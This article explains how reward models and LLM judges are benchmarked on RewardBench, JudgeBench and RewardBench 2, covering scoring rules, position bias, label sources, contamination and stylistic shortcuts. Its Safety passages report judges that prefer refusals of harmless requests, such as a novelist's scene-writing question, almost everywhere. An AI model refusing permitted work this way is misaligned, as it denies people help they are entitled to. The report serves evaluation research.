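# RewardBench and JudgeBench: how easy and hard test sets change what we conclude about AI judges

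## What do reward models and LLM judges do, and how is a verdict marked right or wrong?

Reward models and LLM judges are AI systems that assess the answers of other AI systems. A large language model (LLM) can write many answers to the same request, and its developers often need to know which is better. A reward model gives each answer a number for its quality. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to pick the better answer. RewardBench (2024), JudgeBench (2024) and RewardBench 2 (2025) are public test sets, or benchmarks, that measure how often such systems pick the better answer. Researchers also use such benchmarks to check a judge's confidence, a number meant to be the probability that its verdict is right.

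### Why models compare answers

People can compare answers too, but their time is expensive, and they make mistakes on difficult proofs and long programs. Training a language model also takes far more comparisons than people could supply. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of turning a raw language model into an assistant, the model writes answers, a reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some tasks need no judge because a program can run the code or check the final number, but most requests for advice, explanation or prose can't be checked this way.

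The scores remain useful after training. In best-of-N sampling, a system draws N answers from a model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested this use in *RewardBench 2* by drawing 16 answers per prompt. The extra answers help only if the reward model can identify the good one.

People also use comparisons to rank whole AI systems. According to its *FAQ*, the public website Arena shows visitors two anonymous answers and turns their votes into a leaderboard. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, uses LLMs as judges instead. Under its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, an LLM drawn from a panel of three decides which of two pieces of office work has the better analysis or the more professional presentation. The panel includes models from different companies to limit any bias judges have towards their own model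 family.

### Reward models and the Bradley–Terry formula

To build a reward model, developers usually copy an existing language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. They then train the model on preference pairs, each of which is a prompt with two answers, one labelled better ("chosen") and one labelled worse ("rejected").

The training needs a rule that connects two scores to a preference. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, the paper that introduced RewardBench, give the usual one, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answer A has score $r_A$ and answer B has score $r_B$, the probability that A is the preferred answer is

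$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0. The difference is 1, and the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Only the difference counts, so scores of 12 and 11 also give 0.73. A score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

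During training, the penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the chosen answer. If the chosen answer leads by 1 point, the penalty is 0.31, and if it trails by 1 point, the penalty is 1.31. Reducing this penalty over many pairs raises the scores of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. When Lambert and colleagues test the finished model, they check only whether the chosen answer scores higher, so the model wins the pair whether the lead is 3 points or a hundredth of a point.

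The same formula can rank systems if it gives each system one "strength" instead of giving each answer a score. Arena fits it to human votes. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) fitted it to the verdicts of a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, on five benchmarks with known answers. On four of them, the resulting ranking ordered 6% to 9% of the pairs of systems differently from the ranking by true accuracy. On the fifth, a set of factual questions called SimpleQA, it ordered 20% differently. Yet in almost 60% of the comparisons both answers were right or both were wrong, so the judge could use only surface features to choose between them. A judge can evidently misjudge many single pairs and still rank systems well, provided its errors do not keep favouring the same system. In best-of-N sampling, however, one bad score can decide which answer the user sees. RewardBench and similar benchmarks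 test judges at this stricter level, item by item.

*EnGRICH* (2026) distinguishes scalar reward models, which output only a number, from generative ones, which critique the answers in writing and then state a preference. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it stopped using scalar reward models for tasks that are hard to verify. It now uses a generative one guided by rubrics (written grading criteria), and the same network writes and grades the answers. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), the technical reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3 also describe rubric-like criteria, though often with few details. A generative reward model is hard to tell apart from an LLM judge, and the benchmarks accept both.

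### LLM judges and position bias

An LLM judge needs no special training. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named the practice and studied it systematically in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. In their main set-up, the judge receives a question and two answers, writes an explanation, and names the better answer or declares a tie. In one case, two chatbots had to give three examples of how central-bank bond purchases affect daily life. The first repeated a phrase about the money supply three times, while the second discussed interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4, as judge, called the first answer repetitive and preferred the second.

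Written reasoning can change the verdict. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade pairs of answers to 10 maths questions, showing each pair in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt, in 6 when the prompt called for step-by-step reasoning, and in 3 when it also had a reference solution. GPT-4 could solve at least some of these problems when asked directly, but the wrong answers it was grading misled it.

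LLM judges also have position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. Scalar reward models avoid this bias because they score each answer separately. Zheng and colleagues tested judges for it with pairs of similar answers from GPT-3.5, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65% of the pairs and picked whichever answer came first on 30%. Claude-v1 was consistent on only 24%. The test was hard, because even people could not always tell the two answers apart.

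Newer judges vary widely in how much they favor one position. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with human votes, and measured how far the share of wins for one position strayed from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 points for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen 3 8B was also almost perfectly stable when the same comparison was run again, so rerunning comparisons in the same order will not expose this bias.

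A judge's bias also varies from task to task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of only 4.1 points on MT-Bench. But on SummEval, a collection of text summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 comparisons in which the model's verdict depended on the order of the summaries, and in 794 of them it chose the summary in second place both times. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) partly explains this variation by saying that the bias depends on the task and is strongest when the two answers are close in quality.

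That would make it worse on hard sets, and it does seem worse for most judges. Among the 16 judges that Norman and colleagues tested for this, the median judge changed its verdict after a swap on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of JudgeBench pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on JudgeBench. A flip is often a sign of guessing. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), the verdicts that four judges gave before the swap matched the JudgeBench label on 60–69% of the pairs where the verdict stayed the same after the swap, and on 47–51% of the pairs where it changed.

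The usual remedy for position bias is to show the judge each pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time, and combine the two verdicts. Zheng and colleagues called the result a tie if the verdicts contradicted each other. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) counts a contradiction as an error, on the grounds that the judge is guessing or cannot tell the answers apart.

### Where the labels come from

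A verdict is right if it matches the label, so everything depends on how someone decided which answer was better.

Many labels record which of two answers people preferred. This suits questions where no answer is strictly correct, but people disagree. In their MT-Bench study, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human voters on over 80% of pairs, about as often as the voters agreed with each other. Lambert and colleagues note that disagreement among annotators caps accuracy at 60% to 70% on some older collections of human preferences. A judge that scores 68% on such a set may have almost no room to improve. Human votes also become less reliable as questions get harder, since a hurried reader may choose the longer or more plausible answer.

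Labels are more reliable when they rest on facts that can be checked. Tan and colleagues took exam, logic, maths and programming questions with known solutions, had GPT-4o answer each one several times, and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. Because the same model wrote both answers, their style gives a judge little indication of which is correct. The automatic checks also made mistakes, failing some correct answers because of their formatting, so the team used another LLM to find and remove these. For one part of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues chose instructions that a short program can verify, such as answering without the letter "u".

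Benchmark builders can also plant the error. RewardBench pairs working code with buggy code. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues told models to put subtle factual mistakes in some answers, and produced off-topic answers by altering the prompt the models saw. Because builders control how visible the error is, they strongly influence how hard the item is. Planting an error does not always settle the label. In the factuality part of RewardBench 2, an answer received a label only if two LLMs agreed on whether it was accurate. The team spot-checked the results, but a judge that caught a mistake both LLMs missed would still be marked wrong.

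### Accuracy and chance level

Accuracy is the share of items on which the judge picks the answer labelled better. It means little without the chance level, which is the accuracy that random guessing would get under the benchmark's scoring rule. RewardBench has two answers per prompt, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Most RewardBench 2 items have one right answer among four, so guessing would be right on 25% of those.

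An accuracy of 60% is therefore a weak result on the first benchmark and a fairly strong one on the second. To see how far apart they are, imagine a judge that knows the answer to some share *k* of the items and guesses blindly on the rest. If *c* is the chance level, its accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*, which gives

$$k = \frac{\text{accuracy} - c}{1 - c}$$

| Scoring rule | Chance level | Share of items a judge with 60% accuracy would know |
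|---|---|---|
| Two answers, one verdict | 50% | 20% |
| Four answers, one of them right | 25% | 47% |
| Two answers, right in both orders | 25% | 47% |

Real judges do not divide items neatly into known and unknown, but the calculation puts the scores on a common scale. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, also corrects for chance agreement, which it estimates from how often each verdict and each label occurs. Norman and colleagues recommend reporting kappa as the main figure. In their tests, GPT-4o agreed with the JudgeBench labels 66.7% of the time, and its kappa was 0.31.

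The last row of the table needs a qualification, because JudgeBench has no single chance level for all styles of guessing. A judge that guesses separately in each order is right both times on a quarter of the pairs. One that always picks whichever answer comes first contradicts itself every time and earns 0%. One that guesses once and keeps the same answer after the swap earns 50%. Grading both orders also makes JudgeBench scores look lower than those from one-order tests. Tan and colleagues measured GPT-4o at 56.6% with both-order grading, about ten points below the figure from Norman and colleagues, who used one verdict per pair. Their prompts also differed, so the grading rule may not explain the whole gap.

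### Why easy and hard sets can disagree

Two judges' scores differ only because of items that one judge gets right and the other gets wrong. An easy set has few such items because both judges get most answers right. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, GPT-5.4 scored 94.0% on RewardBench and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 94.3%, a difference of about nine pairs in 2,981, which a few doubtful labels could reverse. On JudgeBench they scored 81.2% and 95.6%, a difference of about 50 pairs in 350. The researchers had switched off GPT-5.4's built-in reasoning, which may have lowered its score more on the harder questions, but someone looking only at the RewardBench scores would have seen almost no sign of the gap.

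A harder test set does not always make it easier to tell two judges apart. If the set is so hard that both judges guess, both score near chance. Two sets may also test different skills, so a judge that is good at predicting what people like may lead on human votes and trail on maths. A hard set can also become easy as models improve. GPT-4o scored close to chance on JudgeBench in 2024, but the same 350 pairs were easy for Claude Opus 4.6 in the spring of 2026.

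## What does RewardBench test, and why has it become easy?

RewardBench was the first public benchmark and leaderboard for reward models. Nathan Lambert and other researchers, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), released it in March 2024. Until then, developers usually tested a new reward model on older collections of human preferences, where disagreement among annotators limits accuracy. Lambert and colleagues instead looked for pairs of answers in which one was worse for a definite reason, such as a bug or a wrong fact. A good reward model could in principle get every such pair right, and several models now come close.

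### What the pairs look like

RewardBench has 2,985 pairs in four sections, called Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. The team took most of the pairs from existing test sets and checked them by hand.

Chat (358 pairs) covers ordinary requests, and the two answers usually differ a lot in quality. In 100 pairs, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen answer and Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model, wrote the rejected one. Another 95 pairs compare Llama 2 Chat 70B with Guanaco 13B because their answers have almost the same average length, so a reward model gains nothing by preferring longer text. Another 68 pairs come from MT-Bench and match answers that GPT-4 scored 9 or 10 with answers it scored between 1 and 5.

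One MT-Bench prompt contains a paragraph about the Amazon and an instruction to count the words "Amazon", "river" and "you" and sort the results by count. The chosen answer gives 2, 2 and 1, and the rejected answer gives 1, 2 and 1. "Amazon" appears seven times, so both answers are wrong, but the label is defensible because the chosen answer at least lists its counts in order.

Chat Hard (456 pairs) has 37 MT-Bench pairs with closer scores and 419 pairs from LLMBar, a test set for LLM judges. Of the LLMBar pairs, 319 are adversarial, meaning that the rejected answer often reads well but addresses a slightly different request. In the largest group, the rejected answer responds to a closely related instruction. In an invented example, a user asks for three tips on growing tomatoes indoors. The chosen answer gives three plain tips, and the rejected one is a polished guide to growing tomatoes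 in a garden.

Safety (740 pairs) tests whether a reward model prefers refusals only when a refusal is appropriate. In 490 pairs the request is harmful, and the better answer is a refusal or another harmless reply. For 200 of these, GPT-3.5 wrote the refusals and an uncensored model called Dolphin wrote the harmful answers. The other 250 pairs have harmless requests that contain alarming words. In one, a novelist asks how best to describe an assassination in a book. The chosen answer gives advice on setting, tension and aftermath, while the rejected answer refuses to help.

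Reasoning (1,431 pairs) is mostly code. It has 164 programming tasks in each of six languages, each with a working solution and a buggy one. The two often differ by only one or two tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads. For example, a function meant to count values above a limit might have "<" where it needs ">". The remaining 447 pairs are maths problems. The chosen answer is the reference solution, and the rejected answer is a flawed attempt by a version of GPT-4, taken from PRM800K, a public collection of model-written solutions with a label on each step.

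The 2024 paper also included four older test sets, with about 17,200 pairs in total. A typical pair in these sets has two summaries of the same text and a label showing which one a person preferred.

### How the score works

Accuracy in Chat, Chat Hard and Safety is meant to be the share of pairs the model gets right. In Reasoning, maths and code count equally, although there are more than twice as many code pairs as maths pairs. The final score is a weighted average, with a weight of 1 for each of the four sections and 0.5 for the older sets combined.

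The best model in the paper was ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, a reward model with 8 billion parameters. It scored 96.9 on Chat, 76.8 on Chat Hard, 92.2 on Safety, 97.3 on Reasoning and 74.3 on the older sets:

$$\frac{96.9 + 76.8 + 92.2 + 97.3 + 0.5 \times 74.3}{4.5} = \frac{400.35}{4.5} = 89.0$$

The sections have equal weight but different numbers of pairs, so one Chat pair affects the final score about four times as much as an average Reasoning pair, even though Chat is the easiest section.

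Some models in the paper have no result for the older sets, so their scores are simple averages of the four main sections. This raises their scores relative to the other models, because almost every model does worse on the older sets. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which has no result for the older sets, scores 88.1 in the paper, 0.9 points behind ArmoRM's 89.0. On the four main sections alone, ArmoRM scores 90.8, and the gap is 2.7 points.

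The public leaderboard now averages only the four main sections, so its scores are not comparable with those in the RewardBench paper. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists ArmoRM at 90.4, while the RewardBench paper lists it at 89.0. The 1.4-point difference seems to come entirely from how the scores are calculated, not from any improvement in the model. If every Safety pair counts equally, as the RewardBench paper's rule requires, ArmoRM's subset results give 90.5 for that section, not the 92.2 in the paper. Averaging the four section scores (96.9, 76.8, 90.5 and 97.3) then gives 90.4.

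Ties also have a small effect on scores. A scalar reward model gets no credit for a tie, because it must score the chosen answer strictly higher. LLM judges seem to get half credit. In the paper's results, Claude 3 Opus scores 95.5 on one set of 100 pairs and Llama 3 70B scores 66.5 on another, and these half points would be hard to explain if every verdict were either right or wrong.

### Some parts were hard in 2024

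The sections differed greatly in difficulty from the start. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy in each section among the 20 best open models in the 2024 paper.

| Section | Pairs | Lowest of the 20 | Highest of the 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | 81.6% | 99.4% |
| Chat Hard | 456 | 47.1% | 76.8% |
| Safety | 740 | 65.8% | 92.2% |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | 72.5% | 97.3% |

Chat was nearly solved when the paper came out, with 18 of the 20 models scoring above 91%. On Chat Hard, three models scored within about three points of the 50% chance level.

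A judge that scores near 50% on average can still do worse than guessing on some kinds of pairs. Starling-RM-34B scored 57.2% on Chat Hard. It got 91% of the ordinary LLMBar pairs right, but only 31% of the pairs in which the rejected answer responds to a similar but different instruction. GPT-3.5 Turbo, used as a judge, got 15% of those pairs right. Guessing would get about half of them right, so these two judges consistently favoured the wrong answer, presumably because it was better written.

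Lambert and colleagues found three patterns in the safety scores. Some models rated refusals higher for harmful requests and answers higher for harmless ones. ArmoRM, for example, was right on 93% of the pairs with dangerous requests and 87% of the pairs with harmless requests that contained alarming words. Other models rated the refusal higher almost everywhere. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat also got 93% on the dangerous requests, but only 42% on the harmless ones. A third group rated the answer higher almost everywhere. Zephyr-7b-gemma got 92% on the harmless requests and 25% on the dangerous ones.

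In the Safety section, refusals or other harmless replies are the better answers in 490 of the 740 pairs, so a model that always preferred them would score about 66% without reading the request. Two models with the same Safety score can therefore have opposite faults, one being too cautious and the other too permissive, and a developer who trains a chatbot with one will get a very different chatbot than with the other.

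### The rise to the ceiling

Starling-RM-34B led the open models when the benchmark opened, according to Ai2's launch post, *RewardBench*. The paper's table gives it a score of 81.4. Within months, ArmoRM reached 89.0. The highest score in the 2026 table by Wu and colleagues is 95.1, for INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B. The score tracker Wizwand's *Reward Modeling* lists a higher score, 97.8, for a much smaller model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M.

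Ten models in the 2026 table score between 93.1 and 95.1. For a model that gets 94% of 2,985 pairs right, sampling error alone is about 0.9 points in either direction, so the order within this group means little. For example, the Chinese company Skywork's newer 8-billion-parameter model scores 93.7 and its older 27-billion-parameter model scores 94.3, although the newer one is well ahead on both of the other benchmarks in the table. RewardBench can still identify a bad reward model, but it is little help in finding the best of the good ones.

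### Have the models simply improved?

RewardBench has become easy largely because language models have improved. General-purpose models are useful evidence of this because their developers did not build them to score well as reward models. GPT-4o scored about 87% on RewardBench in the 2024 results, if each pair counts once. In the 2026 tests by Norman, Rivera and Hughes, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 94%, which cuts the error rate by more than half.

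An average of 95.1 over four sections requires at least 80.4 on Chat Hard, the section with the trick answers, even if the other three scores are perfect. If the other three average 97, it requires about 89. The best open model in 2024 scored 76.8 on Chat Hard, so the newer models could not have reached 95.1 without improving on that section.

Larger models did not reliably score higher. In the 2024 results, the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Tülu 2 scored 71.7, 73.4 and 76.1, but the largest Qwen1.5 chat model scored slightly lower than a version one tenth its size. Newer base models and written reasoning helped more. Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model that scored 87.5 on RewardBench when it judged immediately and 91.9 when it reasoned first.

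RewardBench may also have become easy because recent models were trained on some of its pairs, which have been public since 2024.

### Did the training data overlap with the test?

In the JudgeBench paper, Tan and colleagues call RewardBench's reasoning sets "very saturated", with the strongest model reaching up to 97%. They say contamination is the likely reason, at least for the maths, because developers now widely use PRM800K to train reward models. Lambert and colleagues had themselves warned that some developers might wrongly train on the AlpacaEval and MT-Bench data behind the chat sections.

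The 2024 subset results fit the suspicion about maths. ArmoRM scored 97.3 on Reasoning and GPT-4 Turbo scored 82.7. The whole gap came from the maths pairs, where ArmoRM got 98.7% right and GPT-4 Turbo got 67.3%. On code, GPT-4 Turbo was slightly better, averaging 98% against 96%. It would be surprising if a small reward model really were so much better than GPT-4 Turbo at checking maths but no better at checking code. Training on PRM800K could produce this pattern, and so could a difference in style between the chosen and rejected solutions. The scores alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

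The first version of Skywork's public preference data, which many developers have used, also reportedly contained prompts that closely matched prompts in RewardBench. Skywork released a cleaned version, and its models trained on that version score 93.1 and 94.3 in the 2026 table. Even without the overlap, these models score above the level of early 2024.

Developers can overfit a model to RewardBench without training on copied test items, by keeping the training data and settings that raise its score until the model suits the benchmark's particular prompts and formats. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by rewriting the inputs in ways that should not change which answer is better. Leading reward models did substantially worse on the rewritten inputs, which suggests that some of their accuracy on standard benchmarks depends on familiar wording.

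### Could models use give-away differences?

The chosen and rejected answers in a fair pair differ only in quality, but in RewardBench's maths pairs, people wrote the chosen answers and models wrote the rejected ones. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, point out that people often skip steps in a solution, while models tend to write them out. *AceMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics, adds that the human solutions are typically shorter and less detailed, and suggests that this may partly explain reward models' accuracies above 95%. A reward model could do very well by preferring shorter solutions, without checking the calculations.

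Some of the 2024 results are hard to explain in any other way. A reward model from the OpenAssistant project with only 1.4 billion parameters got 95% of the maths pairs right, while Claude 3 Sonnet, a far more capable model, got 50%. The OpenAssistant model's accuracy was close to guessing on much of the code, at 49% to 68% depending on the language.

A reward model that could not follow the mathematics at all should get about half the pairs right, but one called Beaver got 9% and a small OpenAssistant model got 4%. To be wrong that often, a model has to tell the two kinds of solution apart almost perfectly and prefer the wrong kind. The same difference in style could explain both these low scores and another model's 95%.

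Kim and colleagues built an alternative, RewardMATH, so that writing style would not give away the correct answer. GPT-4 rewrote the correct human solutions in a machine's style, and several models supplied nine incorrect solutions to each problem. The reward model has to score the correct solution above all nine. According to *AceMath*, most reward models did this on about 30% of the problems or fewer.

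The fall from 95% to 30% exaggerates the effect of style, because the scoring rule is also much stricter. If a reward model had an 87.5% chance of ranking the correct solution above each incorrect one, and the nine comparisons were independent, it would rank the correct solution first only 30% of the time. Real comparisons are not independent, since the same correct solution appears in all of them, so the true accuracy per comparison could be much lower than 87.5%. But a score of 30% on RewardMATH does not mean that a model cannot tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The format lowered LLM judges' scores in another way. The project page for *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* reports that most of them scored close to zero, because they rated solutions one at a time and gave correct and incorrect ones the same mark.

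A stricter rule should lower every model's score but leave good models ahead of bad ones, so the change in ranking is better evidence than the change in scores. On RewardMATH, the 1.4-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model fell below another version of Beaver that had ranked last on RewardBench's maths. At least part of the OpenAssistant model's high score on RewardBench's maths must have come from something other than mathematical skill.

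Other sections also contain cues that can give away the right answer. In Safety, refusals are easy to recognise from their opening words, but the section includes 250 harmless requests, which prevent a model from scoring well by always preferring refusals. In Chat, a reward model may recognise the style of the stronger chatbot. Lambert and colleagues guarded against the best-known shortcut, a preference for long answers, by making the chosen answers on average about as long as the rejected ones or shorter. They also warned that the formats in the reasoning section might contain misleading cues.

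Such shortcuts help less on the code pairs and the adversarial pairs in Chat Hard, because the two answers are nearly identical or similar in style. Strong models could already judge the code pairs well in 2024, so the improvement on Chat Hard is the most convincing sign that reward models have become better at the task itself. A high score on the maths pairs is weak evidence that a model can check mathematics.

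## What does RewardBench 2 change, and do its scores predict how well a reward model works in use?

RewardBench 2 is the 2025 successor to RewardBench, and most of its authors again work at Ai2. Its questions are harder, developers are less likely to have trained on them, and most come with four answers instead of two. In experiments, Malik and colleagues found that a reward model's score correlated strongly with its results in use when it picked the best of several finished answers, but much less strongly when it helped train another model.

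### New prompts and more wrong answers

RewardBench's leaderboard no longer accepts new results. According to its Hugging Face page, many of the top models were unintentionally trained on contaminated data.

To avoid this problem, Malik and colleagues took about 70% of the new benchmark's 1,865 prompts from unpublished questions that people had typed into chatbots, obtained through a project called WildChat. The team started with around 3,000 candidates and discarded over a third after manual checks and further filtering. They also compared the prompts with twenty common tests of language models and found no overlap.

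Without that check, the experiments on use would prove little. Suppose a benchmark's maths problems came from a popular test. A reward model that had memorised those problems would score well on the benchmark and also pick answers well on the popular test, so the two results would agree only because of the memorised problems.

Outside the Ties domain, each RewardBench 2 prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, and a reward model must score the right one highest. A random scorer would be right 25% of the time, compared with 50% in the original RewardBench, which leaves more room between a random scorer and a good one. The stricter format also explains part of any drop in scores from the original.

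| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the wrong answers | What decides the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | They contain factual errors | Agreement between two LLMs |
| Precise Instruction Following | 160 | They break a checkable instruction | A short program |
| Math | 183 | They reach the wrong result | A majority vote among models, then a manual check of every item |
| Safety | 450 | They comply when they should not | GPT-4o with written criteria, plus a manual check of half the items |
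| Focus | 495 | They respond to a slightly different request | The way the team produced the answers |
| Ties | 102 | They are wrong answers to a question with several right ones | A manual check |

The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so one Ties prompt affects it almost five times as much as one Focus prompt.

### How far the labels depend on other models

The labels in Precise Instruction Following are the most reliable, because a program can check, for example, whether an answer contains the letter "u". But people may disagree about which answer is better if a brilliant one breaks the rule and a poor one follows it. To limit such differences in quality, Malik and colleagues took all four answers to a prompt from the same model and dropped instructions that ruin almost any answer, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet.

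In Math, several models solved each problem five times, and the most common answer became the reference. A small Llama model then marked each solution against the reference. Because this process made mistakes, the team checked every item by hand.

Factuality depends much more on models' judgement. GPT-4o first sorted individual answers into accurate and inaccurate ones. After the team assembled sets of four answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the most accurate answer in each. The team discarded the sets where the two models disagreed, about 30% of the total. That probably removed many bad labels, but probably also many of the questions whose answers are hardest to verify.

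The same two models later took the test as judges. GPT-4o got 56.8% of the Factuality items right, the lowest figure among the 25 systems in the paper's main table, although the same version of GPT-4o had helped write the labels. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 73.3%, although the team had kept only items on which it had agreed with the label, so it contradicted its own earlier verdict on about a quarter of them. The judging prompts differed from the labelling prompts, and a judge that must pick the best answer overall may not give accuracy the most weight. A wrong verdict in this domain therefore does not always mean that the judge failed to spot an error.

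Factuality includes both mistakes that models were told to insert and mistakes that they made on their own. The second kind was harder for reward models to detect, but it alone would have provided too few items, so Malik and colleagues used both.

The Safety subset takes its prompts from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should decline in whole or in part. The team left out categories where people disagree about how a model should respond, such as requests for subjective opinions. Each item has one answer that declines appropriately and three that comply, so a reward model that always preferred refusals could do very well. RewardBench included 250 harmless requests to detect that bias. Most recent models declined correctly, so the team had to get many of the wrong answers from older or deliberately unsafe models, or by tricking better ones. Reward models may therefore also be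 able to identify wrong answers by their style.

For Focus, an LLM slightly rewrote the user's request, and models then answered the altered version. The team checked that this method worked but did not check each item.

Which models write the answers also matters. Malik and colleagues had reward models score answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models built from Llama, Qwen or Tülu (Ai2's model family) ranked answers from their own family higher than other reward models did. The benchmark therefore mixes answers from 20 models to limit any family's advantage.

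### How the Ties score works

The Ties domain tests how a reward model scores answers to questions that have several right ones. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven right answers. A good reward model should score all seven above "brown" and give them similar scores. Some prompts in the domain have 20 or more answers.

The scoring has two parts. The reward model first has to give every right answer a higher score than every wrong answer. Then the gap between right and wrong answers has to be larger than the spread among the right ones. If $c_{\min}$ and $c_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest scores of right answers, and $w_{\max}$ is the highest score of a wrong answer, the natural way to write the two conditions is

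$$c_{\min} > w_{\max} \qquad\text{and}\qquad c_{\min} - w_{\max} > c_{\max} - c_{\min}$$

Here are some invented scores for three reward models:

| | Red | Green | Violet | Brown | Gap between right and wrong | Spread of right answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 3.4 | 0.6 | Meets both conditions |
| Model B | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 4.0 | Meets only the first |
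| Model C | 5.0 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.2 | 4.2 | Meets neither |

The Ties score is a weighted combination of the two results over all the prompts, but the paper does not give the weights.

An ordinary accuracy test would give Model B full marks, because it ranks every right answer above "brown". But Model B also scores "red" two points above "green", which is an equally good answer. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap is an 88% preference for "red". A chatbot trained with Model B would learn to say "red" nearly every time.

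In five of RewardBench 2's six domains, an LLM judge can either see all four answers together and choose one, or rate each answer from 1 to 10. According to the benchmark's software instructions, as copied on Ecosyste.ms, the sixth domain, Ties, allows only ratings because it has too many answers to fit comfortably into one comparison.

### Scores in 2025 and since

Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, which had the highest RewardBench score in the 2026 table by Wu and colleagues, falls from 95.1 to 76.5, and ArmoRM falls from 90.4 to 66.5. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) lists a RewardBench 2 score of 45.5 for Starling-RM-34B, the leading open model when RewardBench launched.

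The best system in the 2025 paper was an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 77.2. The best dedicated reward model, QRM-Gemma-2-27B, was half a point behind. The 25 systems in the main table did much better in some domains than in others:

| Domain | Lowest of the 25 | Highest of the 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 56.8 | 82.9 |
| Precise Instruction Following | 33.1 | 55.3 |
| Math | 53.4 | 81.1 |
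| Safety | 72.6 | 96.9 |
| Focus | 72.9 | 97.6 |
| Ties | 60.6 | 88.3 |

Precise Instruction Following was by far the hardest domain. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got more than half of it right. INF-ORM and Claude Opus 4 both scored 41.9, which is what a judge would get if it knew 23% of the answers and guessed the rest. A likely reason for the low scores is that the four answers come from the same model and read equally well, so a reward model has to check whether each one follows the instruction. Language models also read text in chunks of several letters, which makes it harder for them to notice a single letter, such as a stray "u". This weakness may matter less in practice, since developers can check such instructions with the same kind of program that made the labels.

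Some of the LLM judges' scores seem to reflect the test set-up more than the judges' skill. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 53.4 on Math, almost 28 points below the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the larger model is unlikely to be that much worse at mathematics. Malik and colleagues tried both ways of prompting each LLM judge and reported the better result, but they note that nobody has settled how best to prompt such judges.

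The team also trained about 120 reward models of its own, which show that models with similar averages can have very different strengths. Two of them started from the same Tülu model with 8 billion parameters, and their overall averages were only three points apart. The one trained on Ai2's preference data scored 74.3 on Factuality and 71.3 on Focus, while the one trained on Skywork's data scored 62.9 and 93.7. The starting model also mattered. A reward model built from Qwen 2.5 7B scored 71.6 on Math, slightly more than one built from a Llama model ten times its size. Scores on the two benchmarks correlated more closely for the team's models than for other developers' models. Malik and colleagues take this as a sign that some developers had tuned their models to the first RewardBench.

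The best RewardBench 2 scores have risen by about nine points since 2025. Wizwand lists 86.5 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M, a small model that also has the site's highest RewardBench score. In *Auto-Rubric* (2025), the open model Qwen3-32B scored 75.6 as a plain judge and 82.3 with written grading criteria. These figures don't include the strongest general-purpose models of 2026, which may well score higher.

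Scores on Precise Instruction Following have improved far less than the average. Qwen3-32B scored only 52.5 on it, even with the written criteria, and the highest score on Wizwand is 57.5, compared with 55.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash in 2025. With only 160 prompts, a score in this range has a standard error of about 4 points, so these three results are practically the same.

RewardBench 2 is still hard for smaller judges. In *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that reasons before it answers averaged 90.1 on RewardBench and 67.6 on RewardBench 2 without the Ties domain. Written criteria don't always help, since the same model dropped to 60.6 when it used criteria it had written itself.

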